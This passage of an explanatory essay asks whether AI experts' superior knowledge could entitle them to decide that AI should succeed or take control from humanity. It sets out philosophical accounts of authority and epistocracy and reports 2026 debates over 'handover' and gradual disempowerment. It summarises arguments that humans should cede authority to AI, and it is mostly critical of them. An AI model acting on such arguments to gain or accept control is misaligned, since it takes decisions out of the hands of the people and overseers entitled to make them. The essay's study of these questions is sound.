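# Whether knowing most about AI gives anyone the right to decide that AI should succeed humanity

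## What it would mean for AI experts to decide humanity's succession

Succession by artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that AI systems will, or should, replace humanity in determining the future. The magazine article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that some technologists welcome succession, arguing that AI systems could become our moral superiors and that people should make way for them, even if this means human extinction. AI researchers know far more than most people about what AI systems can do, and philosophers since Plato have asked whether knowing more gives anyone a right to rule. If the people who know most about AI concluded that succession would be best, would their knowledge entitle them to decide it for everyone else?

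### Succession and handover

Succession could mean that humans die out while AI systems carry on, or that humans live on, perhaps in comfort, with no real say over what happens next. It could also happen without anyone deciding on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental AI development, under existing trends and incentives, could erode human influence over key social systems without any hostile machine or sudden leap in capability. In that case, nobody would have chosen the outcome, so the question of who had the right to choose it would not arise. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how pro-succession ideas spread, predicts ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The distinction matters because someone who thinks succession is inevitable is making a forecast, while someone who thinks it desirable and sets out to bring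 it about is choosing on behalf of others.

Handover is the form of succession in which humans survive and deliberately give AI systems lasting control over their affairs. Writers on AI more often use the broader term "handoff". Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing off trust, which means putting AI systems in a position to do great harm if they chose to, from handing off decisions, which means letting them decide without effective human review. Either can be small. A programmer who accepts nearly everything a coding assistant proposes has handed off some decisions. As a large-scale example, Kokotajlo describes a fictional 2028 in which a human committee formally commands a set of superintelligent AI systems. The systems negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee approves it because all its past objections turned out to be mistaken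 and only wasted time. This case borders on handover because the committee still has formal control but no longer exercises it.

A handoff can also be temporary. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers a handoff by a company, a government, a coalition of governments or humanity as a whole, and suggests that the AI systems might later hand decisions back. If humans can really reverse the handoff, it falls short of handover. But a commenter on the essay points out that institutions can survive on paper while the people in them lose the competence to take back control. An arrangement that everyone intends as temporary could become lasting without anyone noticing.

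Kokotajlo says, in brief, that humans should hand off control to AI systems when the benefits outweigh the downsides. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument for handing off to philosophically reflective AI systems because they are more likely to get important moral questions right. Both address what would be good to do, but leave open who may weigh the benefits and downsides for everybody. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* touches on this question. One reason it gives for AI systems to return control is that the handoff was wrong "without broader consensus".

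### Belief, freedom to act and the right to decide

If a leading researcher announces that a handover to AI would be best, she might want several different things from her audience, and these are easy to confuse.

The most modest kind of authority concerns belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) uses the term "theoretical authority" for someone whose judgement gives others a reason to believe something, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. A practical authority issues directives that give others reasons to act. A patient can accept a diagnosis and still refuse the operation. As David Estlund (2008) observes in *Democratic Authority*, the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, asks why respect for experts should ever take the form of obedience, when one could listen to them carefully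 or give them trophies.

The researcher might instead claim that she is free to act, meaning that she would do no wrong by going ahead. Philosophers call this a liberty, and on its own it gives her little. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "liberty to rule", which justifies a ruler in giving orders and enforcing them, whether or not anyone else has a duty to obey or not to interfere. For most research, a liberty is all that a scientist needs, since people who dislike the project can carry on with their lives. Succession is different because if one group brings it about, it has settled the matter for everyone, so the researcher's claim is about other people's conduct as well as her own.

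The largest claim is a right to decide for everyone. It requires what philosophers call a normative power, an ability to change what people owe to one another. Promising is the everyday example, since a person who promises creates a new duty. A legislature with authority can create duties for other people. When it sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it and a duty not to obstruct the police who enforce it. Some theorists defend a weaker version, in which people owe the state non-interference but not obedience, much like the duty foreign governments have toward a legitimate state.

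People who wanted to bring about AI succession might need very little active help from the public. It could be enough for them if everyone had a duty to stand aside. But a duty to stand aside while others end human control of the future is very heavy, and it seems to need as much justification as a duty to obey.

### Authority, legitimacy and power

Estlund defines authority as one agent's moral power to require or forbid actions by others through commands. He defines legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands because of the process that produced them. The enforcement he has in mind is violence or imprisonment, or the threat of either. Fines count indirectly, because a person who refuses to pay one will normally face something worse.

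He illustrates the distinction with tax. If the state's demand for taxes does nothing to create a moral duty to pay, the state lacks authority in that case. If the state jails you for not paying, and it is wrong to do so, it acts illegitimately. So authority concerns what the person under command must do, legitimacy concerns what the commander may do to her, and in principle either could exist without the other. For example, someone who promises to follow a friend's directions while helping her move house has a duty to follow them, but she may not lock him up if he leaves early.

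Neither authority nor legitimacy has much to do with power in the ordinary sense. A state that lacks both can still be enormously powerful, and Estlund compares such brute power to a knife, which people can use rightly or wrongly. An organisation that controlled the world's most capable AI systems might be able to impose succession on everybody, whether or not it had the right to.

Authority is also easy to confuse with other reasons for doing as one is told. When someone has authority, the fact that they gave an order is itself a reason to comply, and a binding one unless something cancels or outweighs it. Viehoff sets aside two other reasons. People have a duty not to murder whatever the law says, so that duty doesn't come from the law's authority. People also comply to avoid punishment, but a highwayman can give them that kind of reason too. Estlund adds a case in which a brutal dictator's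 petulant child tells a minister to leave the palace, and the minister knows that the dictator will take revenge on the population if he stays. The minister ought to leave because of that danger. The child's command is not itself a reason for him to leave, so the child has no authority over him.

If someone has authority over me, I must sometimes obey them even when they are mistaken. If I had to obey only when they were right, I would be acting because the action was right, and their order would add nothing. Viehoff therefore defines authority so that the duty to obey holds in at least some cases where the directive was the wrong one to give. No one thinks the duty covers every mistake, and Estlund allows that some orders are too gravely wrong to bind anyone.

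Not all writers use "legitimacy" as Estlund does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010), some connect it with the creation of political authority and others with the justification of authority that already exists. Outside philosophy, the word often describes a government whose subjects broadly accept its right to rule. A group of AI experts could have that acceptance and still lack legitimacy in Estlund's sense.

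### The argument from knowledge to rule

Epistocracy is a system that gives people more political power because they know more. Estlund introduced the term for rule by the knowers, and he divides the case for it into three claims: the truth tenet, the knowledge tenet and the authority tenet. Applied to succession, the claims are as follows.

1. There are better and worse answers to the question whether AI should succeed humanity, and what makes them better or worse does not depend on how anyone goes about deciding it.
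2. A relatively small number of people know those answers better than everyone else does.
3. Their superior knowledge warrants their having authority over the others.

For the truth tenet, Estlund needs truth only in a minimal sense, in which "gender discrimination is unjust" is true if and only if gender discrimination is unjust. Accepting the tenet doesn't commit anyone to a theory of what moral facts are made of. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that no political decision is better than any other apart from the procedure that produced it. Estlund argues that this view makes it hard to understand what civil rights campaigners think they are doing. Similarly, a person who opposes succession because it would be a catastrophe already believes that there is a right answer and that the advocates of succession have got it wrong.

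The knowledge tenet is also modest. It requires only that some people judge these matters better than others, perhaps just because of their education or circumstances. It doesn't require anyone to be infallible, or people to agree on who the knowers are. Estlund thinks the tenet is very hard to deny, and he thinks it is compatible with the moral equality of persons, since people can be owed equal respect without being equally wise.

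*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of Estlund's book, notes that many democrats have answered the argument by treating political questions as matters of personal preference, while others have held that political knowledge is evenly spread. Estlund instead grants that some decisions are better than others and that some people know better which are which. He mainly disputes the third claim, the authority tenet, and calls the step from expertise to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

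The strength of that claim depends on its wording. In Estlund's earlier paper, *Making truth safe for democracy*, the epistocrat says only that political knowledge is a strong moral reason for those who have it to hold power. One can accept that and still think other moral reasons defeat it. The later version is about a warrant for authority, and a right to order succession would need a justification at least that strong.

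### The panel

A hypothetical panel of 200 AI researchers has the best forecasting record of anyone. It is right 90% of the time on questions where the public is right 60% of the time. Its members study succession, conclude that it would be best, and order governments and companies to transfer control to AI systems permanently. Anyone who obstructs the transfer will go to prison.

The 60% is the score of the public's collective answer, not of each citizen. If each citizen were right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, independently of the others, a large public's majority vote would almost never be wrong, by a theorem Condorcet proved in 1785. The public would then outperform the panel. Estlund doubts that real voters meet the theorem's conditions, since a shared prejudice can make a whole population do worse than a coin flip.

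On these numbers, when the panel and the public disagree on a yes-or-no question, the panel is usually right. If their errors are independent, the chance that the panel is right and the public wrong is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. The panel is therefore right in 0.36 out of 0.42 cases of disagreement, or about 86%. Someone who only wanted to bet on the answer should side with the panel. But the public is right in the remaining one case in seven, and a mistaken succession may be impossible to undo.

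Two other assumptions in the example favour the experts. A forecasting record tests judgements about what will happen, but the panel has also judged what would be best, and we assume for now that its reliability carries over. We also assume that its members act in good faith, as Estlund does of his knowers, who need only be as well-intentioned as the typical citizen.

The panel holds no office, so its members' claim to authority rests on what they know. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill positions whose authority has some other basis. If a legislature set up a commission on AI and appointed the 200 researchers to it, any duty to obey them would come from the commission's place in the legal system, and less able appointees would have the same powers.

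An engineer who runs part of a national power grid might receive the panel's order to give an AI system permanent control of it. If succession really is best, she may have some reason to help even without the order. Fear of prison would give her a different kind of reason. Neither reason means that the panel has authority over her. The panel has authority only if its order itself puts her under a duty to comply, including in at least some cases where it is mistaken. For her imprisonment to be legitimate, something about how the panel reached its order would have to make it permissible to lock her up for refusing. What, if anything, beyond the researchers' 90% would have to be true before she must comply, or before they may force her to?

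## What AI developers and advocates of succession say about who should decide

No leading AI developer or well-known advocate of succession appears to have publicly made the epistocratic claim that AI experts have the right to make this decision because they understand AI better than other people do. Some say that succession is inevitable, that AI systems would be more valuable than we are, or that they would look after people better than people can. Others say that the public should decide. Of Estlund's three claims, advocates of succession mostly address the first, by arguing that succession would be good, and say little about who has the authority to act on it.

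### Advocates of succession before 2026

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was among the first scientists to welcome succession. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he described future machines as humanity's offspring, and he thought people should give them every advantage and bow out when humans could no longer contribute. He based this view on the successors' value and their kinship with us. But parents who step aside for their children decide only for their own family, while Moravec's advice was for the whole species. He didn't say who could accept it on humanity's behalf.

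Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly took a similar view in an argument with Elon Musk at a party in the mid-2010s. The best-known accounts come from Musk and from the physicist Max Tegmark, who described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people left digital minds free. He called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans first. These accounts are other people's memories of a private conversation, and neither Musk nor Tegmark recalls Page saying that he or Google was entitled to decide.

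Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that succession was inevitable and that people should embrace and prepare for it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no government or other body runs the world on behalf of a united humanity, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. Sutton knows as much about AI as almost anyone, but he doesn't use this as a credential. If he is right that nobody speaks for humanity, then nobody, including Sutton, is in a position to decide for it.

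The entrepreneur Dan Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. He has also called for international coordination in place of a race between AI developers, which suggests that he doesn't want the developers to decide the matter alone. People will disagree about what they would gladly prefer, and his definition doesn't specify whose preference should prevail.

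Sam Altman, now chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, raised the outsider's objection himself in 2016. He told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. If he weren't involved, he said, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the industry, put the remark at the top of an essay on human disempowerment, *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres also accuses Altman of lying about bringing people from every region onto the board, and lists the actual members, who include several business executives, a retired general and a computer scientist. Dropping the plan doesn't mean Altman lied about it, but the vote he described never took place.

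In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that people everywhere should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In 2025, an interviewer for CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He answered that no one had. Both men therefore accept that running a leading AI company does not make them anybody's representative.

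### Musk's "bootloader" and Alexander's "God"

The argument became much more public in the autumn of 2026. On 5 October Musk, who by then had his own AI company, wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. In reactions collected by Torres, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who heads a team on long-term questions at OpenAI, took him to mean that humans are building a successor species.

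Musk's sentence is vaguer than either reading. He praises an outcome without saying whether humans would still be around to see it, or that he or anyone else may bring it about over other people's objections. Mills (2026) points out in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that Musk has also backed technology to connect human brains with computers so that people can keep some advantage. But his post puts him closer to Page's position than to the one he himself took when he argued with Page, and he justifies it by what the successor would achieve.

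Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, wrote the most discussed defence of handover, *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that AI could provide, and considers several forms handover might take. The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, who discusses the essay at length in *Handing over humanity* (2026), thinks he favours the version he calls "God", though she is not certain. In that version, people build a godlike AI, "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the aims they wanted, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

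Alexander bases his proposal on better service to humans and makes it conditional on trust. He isn't claiming the decision for himself or for AI researchers, but someone has to judge whether the condition is met. Teslo doubts that anybody could ever establish an AI system's benevolence well enough. Even if somebody could, the 200 researchers on the panel might be satisfied while most of the public was not, and Alexander's phrase "our own satisfaction" is ambiguous about whose satisfaction counts. If it means the researchers', his proposal would let experts decide after all. If it means everybody's, or a majority's, the proposal needs some kind of public consent and the panel can only advise.

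In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), another essayist, Jack Despain Zhou, describes being disturbed in the same way by Musk's post, Alexander's essay and an essay by Amodei about a future in which AI does everything essential. But the views in the three pieces differ considerably. Someone can want humans to live very well under AI government, as Alexander does, without wanting them to serve as a bootloader for something else.

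### The "silent consensus"

In late October Ball gave a lecture at Harvard about what he calls the "silent consensus", the belief within the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this belief because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good. He said that he despised it. As evidence against it, he said that someone who held the view five or ten years ago and then heard what today's systems can do would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is.

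Ball published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. When Axios asked him about it, he said the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that some people there do think it is good. His evidence is about what other people believe, many of them outside his own company, and he is hostile to the belief he describes.

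Teslo's essay, which came out a week before Ball's, has more direct testimony. An unnamed employee of a large AI company told her he could see no future for humanity except permanent rule by an AI that people can only hope is benevolent. He would have preferred another outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he feared extinction more. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had already found this way of thinking common. She also quotes Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, in which humans are "an intermediary step" whose purpose may be to create their successors. Teslo considers that position rare. Most of the people she describes want humanity to survive and expect that it will, but without being in charge.

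The employee is making a forecast and claims no right to decide. But he works at one of the companies building the technology, so his own conduct is part of what he calls unstoppable. Knowing that a patient will die soon doesn't permit a doctor to hasten the death, and correctly forecasting succession wouldn't permit anyone to hasten it. Teslo has since said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon made the related point that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do. Both remarks appear in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), a survey of the dispute by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

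Teslo herself objects on grounds of consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one.

### What others say about Anthropic, and what Amodei says

On 25 November the news site Axios published Madison Mills's report on views inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had come to agree that people will end up safely giving authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases they ought to do so instead of fighting to keep control. Mills wrote that "Amodei and others" consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person can. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use more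 as evidence of their safety builds up.

In this account, the reason for giving AI authority is that it would serve humans better. The comparison with self-driving cars supports only part of what the sources describe, because a passenger still picks the destination, while an AI system with authority over society would also choose society's goals.

Mills also cited several of Amodei's on-the-record statements. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn things over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists, and he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. The last idea comes closest to government by AI, but he raised it as a possibility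 and did not recommend it. He has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even if that leads to worse decisions. This is strong evidence against reading him as an epistocrat, since an epistocrat thinks worse decisions are a reason to put someone else in charge.

Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, made public through a lawsuit, that included the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

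Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that gains in efficiency or security should never come at the cost of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared government by AI with autocracy, arguing that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

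This is the clearest statement by any head of an AI company on who should decide. Amodei allows that rule by AI might be more efficient or more secure, but says that this wouldn't be enough. Estlund similarly grants that some people know better but denies that this makes them rulers. Amodei doesn't define "legitimacy", so it isn't clear whether he means it in Estlund's sense. A democratic vote for handover would also test Amodei's view, because legitimacy and self-determination might then conflict.

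Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Dario Amodei opposes handing governance over to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would consider limits on AI systems that build more powerful AI systems by themselves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), adds that he wants society, governments, companies and individuals to decide together on AI governance and automation, rather than any single party deciding alone.

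In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz had accepted Amodei's denial a day earlier, writing that it matches everything he could find in Amodei's public record. Mowshowitz also notes that Jan Leike, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus, and that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, wants humans to keep control.

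The disagreement is partly about what the accusation was. Mills's sources spoke of employees, and a chief executive can truthfully deny holding a view that many of his staff hold. Her headline was about surrendering free will, which Amodei rejects, but her opening line was about surrendering "some decision-making power", which he accepts for certain tasks. Williams may still be right about where Amodei's ideas lead, but that would be a criticism of his consistency and wouldn't make his stated view a claim that experts may decide. Even the employees in Mills's account say only that humanity should hand over authority, and none of them claims a right to do it for humanity.

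### OpenAI and the other companies

Altman had been making similar points throughout November. In an interview on 18 November, he said that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", and that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

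On 30 November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published a joint statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that the limits should evolve over time and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI had already committed to something similar in *Introducing AI Futures*, which includes the principle that human political, social and economic institutions should keep the primary role in directing world affairs.

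The statement disavows handing the future over to AI and treats human control as valuable for its own sake. It is less clear who would hold that control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as one for AI labs to agree on. Such limits would leave humans in charge of the future, but a small number of companies would choose how close everyone comes to losing control. The education researcher Stephen Downes criticizes the statement for another reason. His commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, presumably because a limit that evolves can always move.

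Critics of both companies complain that their leaders praise democratic control while carrying on with work the public never approved. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this complaint about Amodei in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), writing that no one voted for the project of replacing people with machines and that no one would. Torres makes it about Altman. Amodei himself accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human agency without changing their products. Mowshowitz writes that most AI companies know people don't want handover but have no better plan, and that they talk about doing something democratic in the hope that a solution will turn up. He thinks the only real alternative that is no worse is not to build superintelligent AI.

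If he is right, a company could sincerely reject handover and still bring it about. It would then have exercised enormous power over everyone without claiming the right to do so. The complaint is that the company had no authority to use that power, and this complaint doesn't depend on anyone believing that those who know most should decide.

### Expertise in the background

These arguments use knowledge mostly as a reason for belief. Teslo warns that closeness to a technology is a poor guide to its effects on society, but she still thinks the people building AI deserve a serious hearing because they are closest to it. This treats them as rather weak theoretical authorities. She wants outsiders to answer their arguments, not to obey them.

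In the silent consensus that Ball described, according to The Harvard Crimson, researchers largely agree that AI will surpass human abilities and that this will make it better suited to run companies and governing bodies. This introduces a second kind of knowledge, the superior knowledge that researchers predict AI systems will have. An argument that AI should rule because it knows best would be epistocratic in form, but it wouldn't give the researchers any right to put AI in power.

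Mills's account of the thinking around Amodei is closest to the panel's position. If refusing to hand over control would be irrational or unethical, a person who refuses is making a mistake, and those who understand AI best might be the first to see it. The panel's order also requires that people who see the mistake may overrule those making it. Mills's sources don't claim this, and Amodei explicitly rejects giving up legitimacy for better results.

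## The case for giving power to those who know most

Philosophers have been much more willing than AI developers to argue that those who know most should have power. The argument goes back to ancient Athens, and Estlund's three claims are a modern summary of it. Its defenders disagree about what rulers must know and how much power that knowledge should give them.

### Plato's ship and Mill's extra votes

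In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that cities, and the human race, will have no rest from their evils until philosophers are kings. He argues that philosophers have knowledge where other people have only opinion. Most people can recognise many just or beautiful things, but philosophers understand what justice and beauty are in themselves, and can order the laws by that standard as a painter works from a model. Socrates thinks such people should obviously guard the state, just as a guard should obviously be able to see.

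In *The Republic*, Socrates's companion Adeimantus objects that most people who keep up philosophy turn into strange monsters or rogues, and that even the best are useless. Socrates replies with a parable about a ship whose captain is strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none has learned how and they insist that it can't be taught. They drug the captain, seize the ship, feast on the stores and call anyone who helped them a skilled sailor. A true pilot has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but this crew dismisses him as a star-gazer, and he is useless only because they refuse to use him. Socrates adds that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man must go to the doctor.

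The parable is persuasive partly because everyone on board wants to avoid the rocks. People who disagree about succession may disagree about where the ship should go. Plato can answer this because his philosophers know what is good as well as how to get it. He also requires them to be truthful, temperate, courageous and just. He thinks a real love of knowledge brings these virtues with it, though he warns that gifted people with a bad education become exceptionally bad. An AI researcher's training teaches neither knowledge of the good nor these virtues. Plato's argument would help the panel only if its members were wise about how to live as well as about machines.

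In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted almost everyone to have a vote. But manual labourers would then be the great majority of voters, and he feared this would lead to a low standard of political intelligence and to "class legislation", meaning laws that serve one class at the expense of the rest. He therefore proposed giving educated people more than one vote.

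Mill considered two people who disagree about a matter in which both have an interest. One of them must yield, and Mill thought it worse for the wiser person to yield to the less wise. He applied this only to joint concerns. In a matter that affects one person alone, that person may follow his own opinion, however much wiser somebody else is. Whether AI should succeed humanity is clearly a joint concern, so Mill's argument at least applies to it.

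Mill looked first to occupation to identify the wiser people. Employers, foremen, bankers and members of the professions would get extra votes, perhaps after three years in the job, and so would university graduates. He rejected wealth as a test, except as a stopgap, because it depends much more on accident than on merit. Anyone, however poor, could earn the same privilege by passing a voluntary examination. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues, against many interpreters, that Mill meant the arrangement to last indefinitely. His own words support this reading, since he calls equal voting "in principle wrong" and says he does not propose extra votes as a temporary evil.

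But Mill held that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else put together. He thought the best position for any group is to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". Otherwise, the educated would start passing laws that favoured their own class. He also thought that people with complete power no longer need to persuade anybody, and soon lose patience with those who tell them they are wrong.

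Suppose that 100 voters in a community of 1,000 qualify for extra votes. Mill's limit would allow them up to eight votes each, or 800 in total against the other voters' 900. Even if they all voted the same way, they would need 51 of the other voters to join them, whereas the panel's order requires no one else's support. Mill also distinguished sharply between having a smaller say and having none. He thought that only a fool would resent others having more say because of their greater ability, but that everyone has a right to feel insulted at being treated as "of no account at all".

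### Brennan's juries

The philosopher Jason Brennan, the best-known modern epistocrat, starts his argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) from criminal trials. He describes three juries that each convict a defendant and later admit how they decided. The ignorant jury pays no attention to the trial. The irrational jury follows some of the evidence but bases its verdict on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The morally unreasonable jury convicts the defendant because he is a Muslim. His book *Against Democracy* (2016) adds a jury that cannot understand the case and one that takes bribes, as Kogelmann recounts in *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022).

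Brennan thinks that none of these defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, and that a government that knows how the jury decided would act unjustly by enforcing it. From this he draws what he calls the competence principle, that it is unjust to use force to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to significantly alter their life prospects, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. He thinks the same applies when a generally competent body makes the decision incompetently or unreasonably.

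A jury that has decided many cases well therefore still lacks authority in a case where it ignores the evidence, even if the defendant is guilty. But the principle doesn't require correct answers, so a jury that weighs the evidence carefully may convict an innocent person and still have authority. Brennan illustrates how a correct decision can still be wrong with a doctor who consults a witch doctor, who finds the name of a drug in a bowl of alphabet soup. The drug may happen to be the right one, but the doctor has still done wrong by exposing the patient to undue risk. It would be intolerable if he could also force the patient to take it.

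Brennan next extends the principle from juries to government. Governments also impose decisions by force, and those decisions can also ruin lives, so citizens have a right to competent police officers, judges and ministers. He then extends it to voters, because they choose the people who hold these powers. If most voters pick a candidate at random, out of wishful thinking or out of racism, they impose a ruler on other people without adequate grounds. Those people include careful voters in the minority, and children and foreign residents who had no vote. He concludes that universal suffrage, as democracies now practise it, is unjust.

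Brennan thinks real voters resemble the bad juries because democracy gives them little reason to do better. In a newspaper article, he compares a vote to a lottery ticket (Brennan 2016). You would probably learn some economics if someone offered you $10 million to pass an introductory course, but you wouldn't bother for a one in 100 million chance of the same prize. He says that hundreds of surveys over 60 years have found the typical voter ignorant or misinformed even about basic facts such as the unemployment rate. He also cites research in which voters punished politicians for bad weather.

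The step from juries to voters is the weakest part of the argument. A jury decides the case itself, whereas voters usually choose officials, who then decide with advice and plenty of room to ignore public opinion. Brennan concedes that good policies sometimes follow bad voting. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go much further, arguing that a well-designed representative democracy can itself put a particularly competent group of citizens in power. But a referendum on succession would be more like a jury trial, because voters would decide the question directly.

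Brennan also has to show that excluding people would be less unjust than including them. For the sake of argument, he accepts Estlund's objection that no exam could separate competent from incompetent voters in a way that all reasonable people would accept. He replies that voting ages have the same fault, since they shut out some capable 17-year-olds and let in many foolish adults, but that this is only a mild injustice. He argues that a good voter exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. However, a 17-year-old gains the vote just by waiting, while an adult who fails an exam has to study and may fail again.

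### Ways of finding the competent

Brennan's simplest proposal is restricted suffrage, in which only people who pass an exam may vote. The United States could use its citizenship test, or the questions political scientists ask voters in national surveys. He suggests letting the public choose the exam democratically, since people might know what a good voter is without being one. He also lists Mill's plural voting as a possibility.

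Another option is the enfranchisement lottery. Shortly before an election, officials would draw perhaps 10,000 citizens at random, and only they could vote, after completing an exercise to build their competence. This method informs voters instead of selecting people who are already informed. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends the lottery against other epistocrats, who doubt that it would produce a more competent electorate.

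The epistocratic veto leaves elections and legislatures as they are and adds a council whose members have passed a demanding test. The council could strike down laws but not make them, appoint anyone to office or issue decrees. Simon Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, objects that even this would weaken one of the main benefits of universal suffrage. By extending the vote, elites made the poor a promise that was hard to revoke, and a council whose preferences differ from the typical voter's would partly revoke it. He leaves open how large the effect would be.

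One of Brennan's proposals is the "simulated oracle". Everyone votes, states their policy preferences, takes a short test of political knowledge, and reports details such as age, income and race. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would want if it were better informed. Suppose that 60% of adults rent their homes and 40% own them, and that 70% of well-informed renters and 30% of well-informed owners support some policy. In the simplest version of the calculation, informed support is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, and the policy passes. If the country instead let only the well-informed vote, and three-quarters of them were owners, support would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%, and the policy would fail. The oracle is meant to add knowledge without giving better-educated groups more weight.

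Ahlstrom-Vij defends a similar scheme under the name "modelled democracy" and thinks Brennan is wrong to call it epistocracy, because everyone keeps the vote. Applied to succession, the scheme would estimate what the public would want if it knew more about AI, which could easily differ from what AI researchers want. The estimate assumes that uninformed people would come to agree with informed people of the same age, income and so on. That assumption is risky for AI, since many of those who know most about it may have studied it because they were already enthusiastic.

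### Jeffrey's expert institutions

Anne Jeffrey argues in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* that certain expert institutions can have authority because of what they know, without getting it from voters or elected officials. Such an institution has the best available knowledge of a subject that is not mainly political, such as medicine or climate science, and non-experts would normally be irrational to disbelieve it. Its directives bind citizens and are enforced by the police and courts, so a body that only makes recommendations to a legislature does not qualify.

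One of Jeffrey's examples is the response to Hurricane Katrina. Many people blamed the slow relief effort on the inexperienced director of FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, and on state and city leaders who delayed declaring an emergency. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that a finding by the forecasters would automatically trigger the agency's powers.

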